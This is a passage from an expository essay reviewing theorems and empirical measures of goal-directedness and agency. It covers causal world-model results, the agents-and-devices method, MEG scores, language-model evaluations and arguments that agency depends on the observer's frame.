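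The average score was only 6.2 points higher when the rule stayed the same, and GPT-6 Sol hardly improved. Finding the rule in the first place seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the change. However, the researchers deliberately kept the changes moderate, so an agent that missed one might not have lost many points. The researchers also compared what the agents said about the rule before and after the change, to score how well they identified what had changed. GPT-6 Sol scored 47.6 out of 100 and Gemini 63.7, so they revised their view of the rule only in part.

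Some agents revise explicit rules about their surroundings. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent had to find which of three keys opened a door, and the correct key changed without notice after 20 of 40 episodes. An agent that tested and revised its rules solved 69.6 percent of episodes, compared with 1.3 percent for a version with fixed rules. The change of key explains only part of this gap, because some tasks also had requirements missing from the initial rules.

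Both people and language models can reverse their responses after a single error. In a task described in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the correct responses reversed without notice, and accuracy fell to almost zero on the next trial before recovering. But the researchers had sorted the sessions by whether accuracy recovered right after that error, so the result shows that such fast reversals occur but doesn't show how common they are.

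Training affects whether an agent can adapt in this way. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes agents trained further on records of earlier runs. When the command "go to" was changed to "navigate to", they kept issuing the old command despite repeated error messages. Agents without the extra training almost never did so. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), researchers trained small networks on 9 million puzzle games and then rewarded them for winning. The rewards made the networks switch more decisively after a failure if switching had succeeded often enough during training, but strengthened their initial preference if such successes were rare.

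Training therefore explains why some of these agents adapt and others do not, but the agent, not the training process, is what adapts during a run. A mouse's ability to learn likewise comes from evolution, but the mouse itself learns where the cheese is.

### What broad adaptation requires

An agent that switches after every failure needs to know very little about its surroundings. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Everitt show that adapting well to many different changes requires much more knowledge. They measure performance by regret, which is how far an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. They prove that if an agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model is exact if regret is zero, and its errors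 grow in proportion to regret when regret is small. Conversely, anyone with an approximate causal model can use it to find policies with low regret after such changes.

The proof is a method for extracting the model from the system's choices. Suppose a woman scores 1 if she takes an umbrella on a wet day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. We want to learn the chance of rain, *r*, when someone forces the air pressure down. We tell her that with probability *q* someone will force the pressure down, and that otherwise someone will keep the day dry. The chance of rain is then *qr*, and she should take the umbrella if it is above one half. We raise *q* from zero until she does. If she switches at *q* = 0.625, then

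*r* = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

We can repeat this after forcing the pressure up, and after pushing a barometer's needle up or down. Where the chance of rain is below one half, we mix in a day when rain is certain instead of a dry day. If she always chooses well, her switching points will show that rain depends on the pressure but not on the needle. Someone who knew only that a low needle goes with rain would take an umbrella after we pushed the needle down, and would often not need it.

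The theorem requires the woman to choose well after a very wide range of changes. These include fixing or reversing the value of any variable in the environment, even one she cannot observe, and every random mixture of such changes. She is told what has changed, but Richens and Everitt argue that this only makes her task easier, so she would need at least the same knowledge if nobody told her. The best policy must also depend on the environment, since otherwise she could do well without knowing anything about it. The theorem covers "almost all" environments. One exception is an environment where a variable affects how widely the utility varies but not its average. Such a variable never changes the best choice, so nobody could infer it from her choices.

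The 2024 theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect anything in the environment that then affects the utility, which matters especially for the adaptation criterion. Taking an umbrella does not change the weather, but the mouse's choice changes its position and so whether it gets the cheese. The theorem therefore does not cover the mouse. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment.

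### New goals in an unchanging world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what a system must know to pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. Suppose the mouse can return to the middle square after each step, and we can set its goals. We give it 100 attempts to go right and let it choose between two goals, landing on the right more than *k* times or landing there at most *k* times. It has to show its choice by its first move. The first goal is easier when *k* is small and the second when *k* is large. A capable mouse will switch from the first goal to the second when *k* is about 75, from which we can infer that each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 0.75.

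In general, the method recovers the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another. Suppose that the system can pursue goals with up to *n* stages, and that its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For *P* = 0.75 and *n* = 101, this is about 0.06 for a perfect system and 0.09 for one guaranteed to succeed only half as often as a perfect one. A system therefore needs an accurate model to pursue long goals, even if it often fails at them. Short goals may not require a model, since Richens and colleagues also prove that a system can be perfect at every goal it must reach in its next step even though nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

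The method was tested in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained system failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the systems learned to handle longer goals. The theorem also assumes that the system can observe the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this restriction.

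Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. If air pressure and a barometer's needle always change in the same time step, a system can plan by predicting the two together, without knowing which moves the other. It needs to know this only if someone may interfere with one of them. The 2024 theorem, which concerns changes to the environment, is therefore more relevant to the adaptation criterion.

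### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems connect behavior to inner structure only in the sense that someone could work out a model of the environment from the system's policy. Richens and colleagues note that their result does not show that the system uses such a model to plan. A printed table of the woman's switching points would contain the same information about rain, but nobody would say that it understands the weather.

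We can also learn little from the theorems about systems that adapt only narrowly, such as the player with two arms. The language-model agents that kept using broken tools do not meet the 2024 theorem's conditions either, so we cannot use it to determine whether they have a causal model.

The theorems also do not show which part of a system contains the model. The 2024 proof uses only the policy that results from each change, whether the system worked it out itself or acquired it through retraining. If designers build a new thermostat for every kind of heater, the designers and thermostats together may meet the theorem's conditions, even if only the designers have the causal knowledge. To find out which part has this knowledge, an investigator would have to test the parts separately, for example by changing the heater without letting the designers replace the thermostat.

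## Measuring how far behavior fits a goal

The old man who walks to the bakery's former corner fails the adaptation criterion, but if we suppose that he wants bread, we can predict when he will go out, which way he will turn and what he will ask for. Dennett, whose account of agents underlies that criterion, also held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Some researchers have used this idea to build measures that grade a system by how well a goal predicts what it does, without testing whether it would adapt if its actions had different effects.

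### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways to explain a system's behavior, as a device or as an agent. A device follows a table that gives a response to each input, while an agent chooses whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't by itself explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A neural network trained to play the board game go is easier to predict as an agent, because the goal of winning takes a few words to state, while the network's mechanical description is a huge list of numbers. A thermostat falls in between, since "heat when it is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

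Let *A* be the probability of the observed behavior if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals under consideration. Let *D* be its probability if the system is a device, averaged over all the tables. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence) gives the probability that the system is an agent as

*A* / (*A* + *D*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. A device responded only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allowed about 280 trillion different response tables.

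In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and the agent hypothesis made this route about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis did. In another, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The agent hypothesis still made this route nearly 100,000 times as probable, because the balloon was hard to reach by following a simple table. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent hypothesis did.

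The method compares only two hypotheses, agent and device, so it can favor one even when neither fits. For example, after the triangle took 100 random steps, the method gave it a 92 percent probability of being a device. The result also depends on which goals the investigator allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned away toward another. If an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the device hypothesis fitted about a trillion times better, but if agents could change goals, the agent hypothesis fitted better by an even larger factor. The method classified the triangle as a device when it followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues note that one might say it wanted to avoid walls, but they prefer the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their calculation could not test this preference, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

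A longer list of devices creates another problem. If it includes every possible computer program, some of those programs will plan the best route to a balloon and follow it, so the device hypothesis can never fit much worse than the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take longer to run. But their method does not count the computing time agents use for planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent unless the investigator penalizes agents too. They accept that the result depends on such choices, and call it a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

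### Too few actions and accidental success

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this method. The first is that it cannot work when a system has very few possible behaviors. If a mouse chooses once between left and right, "it went left" is already as short as any description of a goal, so mentioning the cheese doesn't shorten the description. Repeated trials help only partly. Over 100 trials with the cheese in different places, "it goes to the cheese" is much shorter than a list of 100 turns but, as with the thermostat, no shorter than the device rule "turn toward the smell".

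The other objection is that the method considers only what a system does, so it may credit behavior that is best for some outcome by accident. Kenton and colleagues use the rock in the pipe as their example, but a rock that lies still is very easy to describe as a device. A wind-up toy is a better example. Suppose the pins on its drum produce a fixed series of 50 turns that happen to take it through a maze to a piece of cheese. Describing the toy as a device requires listing the turns, whereas the goal of reaching the cheese predicts them in a few words. Such an accident is extremely unlikely, but if it happened, the method would classify the toy as an agent. Moving a wall of the maze would reveal the mistake, because the toy would still make the same turns.

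The two approaches also disagree about the trained Go network. It fails the adaptation criterion, like other networks whose training has stopped, but the goal of winning predicts its moves far better than any short list of reactions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes toward it 80 percent of the time.

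To score the mouse, we need to know what behavior the goal of getting cheese predicts. It would be too strict to predict perfect behavior, since real animals make mistakes. MEG therefore uses a family of predictors, one for each level of success, and each predictor is as random as it can be while still reaching that level. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For the mouse, the family consists of "it goes toward the cheese with probability *p*", for every *p* from 0 to 1. The score is the accuracy of the best predictor minus the accuracy of a random guess:

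MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *p*(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *s* is what the system observes, *a* is what it does, *n* is the number of actions it could take, and *p*(*a* | *s*) is the probability a predictor gives to the action. Σ sums over the system's decisions, E averages over its actual behavior, and max selects the best predictor.

For this mouse, the best predictor has *p* = 0.8. With natural logarithms, its average accuracy is

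0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50,

and that of a random guess is log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, its total score is about 3.85, which means that this record is about 47 times as probable under the best predictor as under a coin toss.

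They proved that the score has three properties:

1. It stays the same if someone adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any number except zero.
2. It is never negative, and it is zero for random behavior. It reaches its maximum, the sum of log *n* over all decisions, when the system always takes the only best action.
3. It is zero for any goal that the system's decisions cannot affect.

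The first property matters because utility has no natural unit. The formula that MacDermott and colleagues started from predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese 88 percent of the time if the cheese is valued at 1 and its absence at −1, and 98 percent of the time if the values are 2 and −2. A mouse that always went to the cheese would then seem more strongly directed at the goal with the larger values, although both sets of values describe the same goal.

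Since the multiplier can be negative, a goal and its opposite get the same score. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score reflects how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely to be one as always getting it. They add that one could give a negative score to behavior that does worse than chance. Without this change, a high score shows that the mouse's behavior depends on the cheese, but not that the mouse wants it.

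MEG compares a goal only with chance, not with a mechanical explanation, so it handles the rock less well than the agents-and-devices method does. Suppose a modeler treats the rock's size as a decision with ten possible values, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock always has that size, so by the second property it gets the maximum score of log 10, or 2.3. If the model also includes pipes of ten equally common widths, the same rock blocks one in ten of them and scores zero. Varying the pipe therefore excludes the rock, as it does under the adaptation criterion, but only if the modeler thinks to include that variation. The marble passes even when its conditions vary. If someone tilts the bowl left or right at random, the goal of reaching the lowest point predicts the marble's direction every time, and the marble scores 0.69, as much as a perfect mouse.

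The measure also has trouble separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, when a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. A mouse on the ice that always chose right would score 0.69 both for getting the cheese and for reaching the right-hand square. Kenton and colleagues separate these goals by changing the effects of the mouse's choice, whereas MEG takes those effects as given. The theorem is still useful, because someone who suspects that a system is pursuing a distant outcome can look for evidence in how it treats nearer ones.

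### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. A traveler starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. On 30 percent of moves, wind pushes the traveler one square further up than intended. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, entering a cliff square loses 10, and entering any other square loses 1. The researchers scored how well each policy fit this reward, and how well it fit the most predictive utility function they could find with a small neural network.

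The first experiment mixed random moves into the best policy. When 10 percent of moves were random, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. The scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9 at 50 percent, and both were below 0.1 at 90 percent.

Without any random moves, the best policy scored 37.8 for the actual reward in the other experiment, so a few random moves removed most of the score. This is probably because MEG's predictors assign lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, whereas these policies were as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system can therefore pursue a goal fairly well and still get a low score if its serious mistakes are as common as its minor ones.

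The other experiment extended the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. More policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best utility function found stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal limited to those squares predicted its behavior better than the full goal did. With one square, this score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the actual reward. This can happen because the search may stop before it finds the best function.

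### Choosing variables and changing conditions

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator includes. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because one can always say that its goal was to do exactly what it did. Scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore be uninformative. If the investigator leaves out the outcome that the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of such evidence does not mean the system is not goal-directed.

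The score also depends on the conditions in which the system acts. Two policies that differ only in their first move could get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of a maze, where one reliably finds food and the other wanders. A goal that predicts behavior well in one setting may also fail in another. The network that learned to go right would get the maximum score for reaching the cheese as long as the cheese stayed on the right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring behavior after interventions might distinguish true goals from goals that merely coincide with them.

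Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied the theoretical limits of predicting an agent from its behavior alone, without such interventions. They assumed that an internal model of the world guides the agent, and derived bounds on what it will do in new environments, given its past behavior.

### Whether any such measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and several of their cases are variations on the mouse in the corridor. In the first, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good for getting cheese, and wandering at random can't be distinguished from pursuing it. They conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

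However, this mouse scores zero by the third property. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score possible here, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. But the behaviors are equal only in that none provides any evidence of that goal. The measure's real weakness in this case is that it can miss a goal. A mouse that searches every corner for missing cheese also scores zero, as would Scheffler's prospector, although both are plainly looking for something. An investigator could detect the mouse's goal only by including trials with cheese.

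They also imagine replacing the mouse with a stone that cannot move, and accept that the third property may already handle this case. They are less sure about a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, since the mouse's choices still lead to different squares before it falls in. But if the goal is only to end up in the hole, every policy has the same expected utility. The family of predictors then contains only the random one, so the score is zero however the modeler draws the diagram. The score can be higher for a different goal that also depends on how quickly the mouse gets there.

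In another case, two mice each take account of what the other does. A diagram of their choices therefore contains a loop, which the causal models behind MEG do not allow. Treating the case as a game avoids the loop, but the investigator must then assume that the mice either cooperate or compete, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The loop disappears if each mouse responds to what the other did a moment earlier. An investigator can then score one mouse and treat the other's behavior as part of its surroundings, although the score will apply only when the mouse is with that companion. A quantity can also be definite even if it takes too much calculation for anyone to work out. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence", though they think it may be evidence of an inadequate model.

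Deciding how finely to specify a goal is harder. Suppose half the trials use cheddar and half use brie, and the mouse always goes to the cheese. The goal "any cheese" predicts every choice and scores 0.69. The goal "cheddar" predicts the choices in the cheddar trials but does no better than chance in the others, so it scores 0.35. If every trial uses cheddar, both goals score 0.69 and the record does not favor either. None of the three properties helps, because they apply to a goal already specified. The score depends on the mouse, the goal and the trials, and the investigator has to choose the goal and the trials.

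Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept these measures as practical tools, provided that researchers use them in suitable settings and make the measures' assumptions prominent.

### Reading goals from a network's weights

An investigator might avoid these choices if the goal could be found inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this approach on up to 1,000 neural networks. They trained each network on one of two tasks, each of which was to sort points into two groups that a straight boundary could separate. They trained other programs, called probes, to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. When there was enough data to judge, the probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that a network can implement the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

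The result supports only the narrower conclusion that these probes failed to identify, from a network's weights, which task it had learned. If the two tasks require different answers for some points, anyone could identify the task by running the network on those points. The weights determine those answers, so they contain the information the probes missed. The probes may have failed because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and each arrangement changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of probe might explain the failure, though they saw the same result with two types. It is also doubtful that these networks had goals in the relevant sense, since they only sorted points and did not act on anything.

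### How fully language models use their abilities

Poor results can mean that a system is not pursuing a goal or that it isn't good at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

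(actual result − random result) / (best result with the same abilities − random result).

For example, suppose random choices produce a tower 15 centimeters high, and a model can measure blocks well enough to build one 18 centimeters high. If it builds one 17 centimeters high, it scores two thirds.

The tests used three, four or five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimeters high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was typically off by up to a tenth of the height. One task was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. In another, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build those towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task was the same, except that the model had to measure the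 blocks first.

To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers gave it each step as a separate task, such as finding the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations to see how high a tower it could have built with errors of that size. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poorly matched towers without taking any more. Longer transcripts don't fully explain this decline, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single transcript.

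Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. According to the online commentary *GDM paper*, both scored over 95 percent and GPT-4 over 70, which leaves little room to tell better models apart. All eight models are now far behind the best, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

The score differed from plain task success. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to order, but its score was lower because it did no better than other models when it also had to decide which towers to build. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not close the gap.

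A model that stops measuring early may still be goal-directed if goals other than the one in the prompt count. Developers may have trained it to keep its output short and finish promptly, and stopping early would serve those goals. Similarly, a shopper who compares prices in only two stores may care more about saving time than saving money. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure goal-directedness only toward the goal in the prompt.

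Their ratio also cannot serve as a criterion of purpose, because a thermostat that always did as well as its parts allowed would score 1. For the stone and the black hole, which Rajcic and Søgaard suggest this method might handle, the ratio is zero divided by zero, because the random result and the best result are the same in each case.

### Comparing a model's moves with its picture of the grid

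Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal states as well as its behavior. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move one step at a time toward a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with the whole grid visible. The model chose a best move 97.3 percent of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7 percent in the largest. It always chose a best move in grids without walls, but did so 66.6 percent of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

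The model was less consistent when the grid contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. These moves are errors if an investigator scores only the stated goal, but including the key among the outcomes might reveal a second goal.

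A model can also make a bad move because it represents the grid inaccurately. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and used them to reconstruct the grid. The better type of probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly, and its estimates of the model's position and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. They then checked whether each bad move would have been a good one in the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9 percent would have been, and the researchers attribute a substantial share of the failures to inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

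That figure should be compared with chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so a move has about an even chance of being right for a randomly placed goal. In a maze, usually only one direction is right. The rate fell in the same way, from 88.4 percent in grids with few walls to 37.4 percent in mazes. The model's moves also fitted the true grid somewhat better than the reconstructed one, at about 87 percent against 82.5 percent. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the reconstructed grids accounted for more moves than the true grid did, but each added position gives a move another chance to count as right.

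The researchers also altered the activations directly to see whether the model would move differently. Its choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. Altering single layers had no effect at the points in the transcript where the probes had found the map, so these experiments do not show that this map guides the model's moves.

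## Do the criteria depend on the observer's choices?

Whether GPT-OSS-20B's detours to the key count as mistakes depends on which outcomes an investigator includes, and other criteria left room for similar choices. The 1943 definition covered behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and Nagel's independence condition excluded the marble under some descriptions but not others. These cases suggest a general argument:

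1. Whether a system counts as purposive varies with the frame.
2. The choice of frame is arbitrary.
3. Therefore, purposiveness is not a fact about the system alone.

Abel and colleagues argue this way about agency, by which they mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue against objective measures by appealing to a similar dependence on models.

### Leaving out and merging variables

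A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. Kenton and colleagues work out what their algorithms would find in this example with three sets of variables.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
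| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the first model, the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop read blueprints by another convention or people measured temperature on another scale. In the second, a different scale changes which thermometers the workshop produces, so the algorithms label the thermometer a decision. The third model has no readings and shows only that the designer draws whatever blueprint will produce a certain kind of thermometer.

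The thermometer is therefore a means in one model, a decision in another and a goal in the last. Kenton and colleagues deny that the first two models contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between them. When the model includes the blueprint, the mechanism is how the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers. When it doesn't, the mechanism is the overall mix of thermometers the workshop produces, which already reflects the designer's influence. The thermometer is a decision only in the sense that somebody decided which kind to make.

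The labels also change predictably when a model omits variables. According to Kenton and colleagues, omitting a decision turns the variables it directly affects into decisions, and omitting a goal turns the variables that directly affect it into goals. This is the beginning of a rule for converting between frames, which velocity has and purpose seemed to lack. The rule has exceptions, and it only converts from a larger model to a smaller one.

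Merging variables can change the number of agents. The detailed model of the actor-critic program contains two agents, while the coarser one contains a single agent that seeks reward. Both counts can be correct, just as a couple who run a bakery can be counted as two people or as one business.

Kenton and colleagues also describe an incorrect model of the same program. The researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that someone might, with apparent good reason, draw the critic as an agent and the actor as an ordinary mechanism. An analysis of that diagram would wrongly imply that the program is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. Experiments on the detailed set of variables would expose the mistake, because the actor's policy changes when the rule that determines its utility changes. Once investigators have chosen the variables, experiments determine how those variables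 should be labelled.

### Four conditions for agency

Abel and colleagues take most of their account of agency from earlier philosophical work. On this account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to pursue them. They claim that each of these conditions depends on the frame.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick may count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program might enclose its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers, and the program's best policy can change with the boundary. They acknowledge that this condition may seem different from the others, since choosing a boundary means choosing which system to ask about, but they reply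 that their argument doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

The claim about goals relies on how easily an observer can invent them. Someone could say that a broken thermostat with a constant output has the goal of producing that output. Researchers who infer rewards from behavior face a mathematical version of this problem, because a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behavior. They have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple rewards. But Abel and colleagues say that behavior does not determine the reward *without intervention*, and the adaptation criterion uses interventions. The broken thermostat fails this criterion under any description of its goal, because its output stays the same however an experimenter changes the effects of that output.

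To argue that adaptivity is frame-dependent, they quote a 1963 remark by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh that "every system is adaptive with respect to [something]", so that what matters is what it is adaptive to. However, the question of what a system is adaptive to has definite answers. A thermostat adapts its heating to cold nights and open windows but not to a reversed heater. "Adaptive" is incomplete until someone says to what, just as "taller" is incomplete until someone adds "than her brother", but the completed statement is not a matter of opinion.

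Abel and colleagues add that a policy with a fixed response to each input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of policy does. Their frames therefore include standards for what counts as adapting or pursuing a goal, as well as boundaries and variables. Changing a standard changes the question. When astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excluded Pluto, the official number of planets fell from nine to eight, but Pluto itself did not change. Similarly, the policy's output can change while the policy stays fixed, and people use "adaptive" for both kinds of change.

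The conclusion also doesn't follow from the four claims. The claims are that the verdict on one condition or another varies between frames in some cases, in many, or in nearly all. But an agent has to meet all four conditions, so a system that fails the same condition in every reasonable frame is not an agent in any of them, even if the verdicts on the other conditions vary. The rock that tumbled into the pipe would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider, whichever other variables a modeler adds. If adapting means what the adaptation criterion says it means, the rock is not an agent in any reasonable frame.

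### What makes an agent disappear

The claim about the source of action bears most directly on the adaptation criterion. Abel and colleagues contrast a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. They claim that in some cases one plausible set of variables identifies an agent and another "refutes the presence of an agent". They adapt this claim from Kenton and colleagues, but the thermometer example does not establish it, since all three models contain a decision and a goal. A model with just the blueprint and the reading should contain both too. The agent disappears only from models with a single variable, which nobody would use to look for an agent.

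The woman with the umbrella is a better case. She decides each morning whether to take it without knowing the weather, and she wants to have it on wet days but not on dry ones. Suppose that a model includes the umbrella, the rain, and whether the two match. The algorithms label her choice a decision and the match a utility. If a researcher who studies how umbrella carrying varies with the weather leaves out the match, the woman's policy still responds when rain becomes more common. But the arrow representing this response is terminal only if the response stops once the umbrella has no effect on anything else in the model. The umbrella already has no such effect in this model, so the response continues, the arrow is not terminal, and the algorithms find no agent.

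This is also an exception to the rule about labels. Rain directly affects the match, but it does not become the woman's goal when the match is missing. The rule works for the thermometer because its three variables form a chain, in which each affects the next.

The smaller model doesn't show that the woman lacks a purpose, because it leaves out everything her choice was meant to affect. Even in this model, her policy depends on how often it rains, which is a clue that she has a purpose. Kenton and colleagues' example without agents has no such links between mechanisms.

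An agent can also disappear from a model that is too detailed. A model of the mouse could have a variable for the strength of every connection between its nerve cells. When the mouse learns that the cheese has moved, these variables change, but the physical laws that relate them do not. No mechanism adapts, so the model contains no agent, and an equally detailed model of a person wouldn't contain one either. The homeostat's changes of rule disappeared in the same way when its switches counted as variables. The mouse example supports Abel and colleagues' claim better than the thermometer does, because a neuroscientist might have good reasons to use such a model.

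But if the detailed and ordinary models are both accurate, they predict the same behavior. Both imply that the mouse will turn left after a week of finding cheese on the left. Someone could calculate a room's temperature from a list of the positions and speeds of all its molecules, even though the list does not include the temperature. Likewise, the detailed model contains the information that the mouse would adapt, although the algorithms would not find it when applied to that model.

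In other cases, the verdict changes because the observer is judging a different system. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is. These verdicts are compatible, just as a car cannot choose a route but a car and its driver together can.

### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the commitments in a frame arbitrary. They also suggest that Dennett's views could lead to a principle for selecting frames by predictive or explanatory power, though they think it is unclear which principles are defensible. If any such principle is defensible, some frames are better than others and the second premise is too strong.

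People who build causal models already follow rules that exclude some variables. Kenton and colleagues recommend that a variable's values be mutually exclusive and cover every possible outcome. The variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another by definition. For example, a model should not include the rock's width, the pipe's width and the ratio between them, because an experimenter could not widen the pipe while holding the other two fixed.

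McDonald argues in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* that causal theories based on interventions presuppose the two rules about a variable's values. Both rules depend on assumptions about what is possible. "Left" and "right" cover all the mouse's options only if the mouse cannot stay where it is.

Another rule is that interventions on a variable should be well defined. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives total cholesterol as an example that breaks this rule. In the usual version of the example, one kind of cholesterol promotes heart disease and another protects against it, so the effect of raising the total by 10 units depends on which kind someone adds, even in a perfect experiment. A model of the mouse could have the same problem if it included the total amount of bait on the right, counting cheese and poison together. Doubling the total might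 attract the mouse or repel it, so there is no single way its policy responds to the total.

*But Where Do the Variables of My Causal Model Come From*, an online article, gives a more general test. A variable is a good choice if a given value of it has the same effect regardless of the lower-level details. Room temperature passes this test for a thermostat because many different arrangements of molecules at 19 degrees produce the same heating. Total cholesterol fails because its effect on heart disease depends on how much of it is LDL and how much is HDL.

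None of these rules refers to purpose, so an investigator can apply them without first deciding which systems are purposive. However, many sets of variables satisfy the rules. For example, the marble's position and velocity satisfy all of them, even though the marble met Nagel's condition because it was described in those variables.

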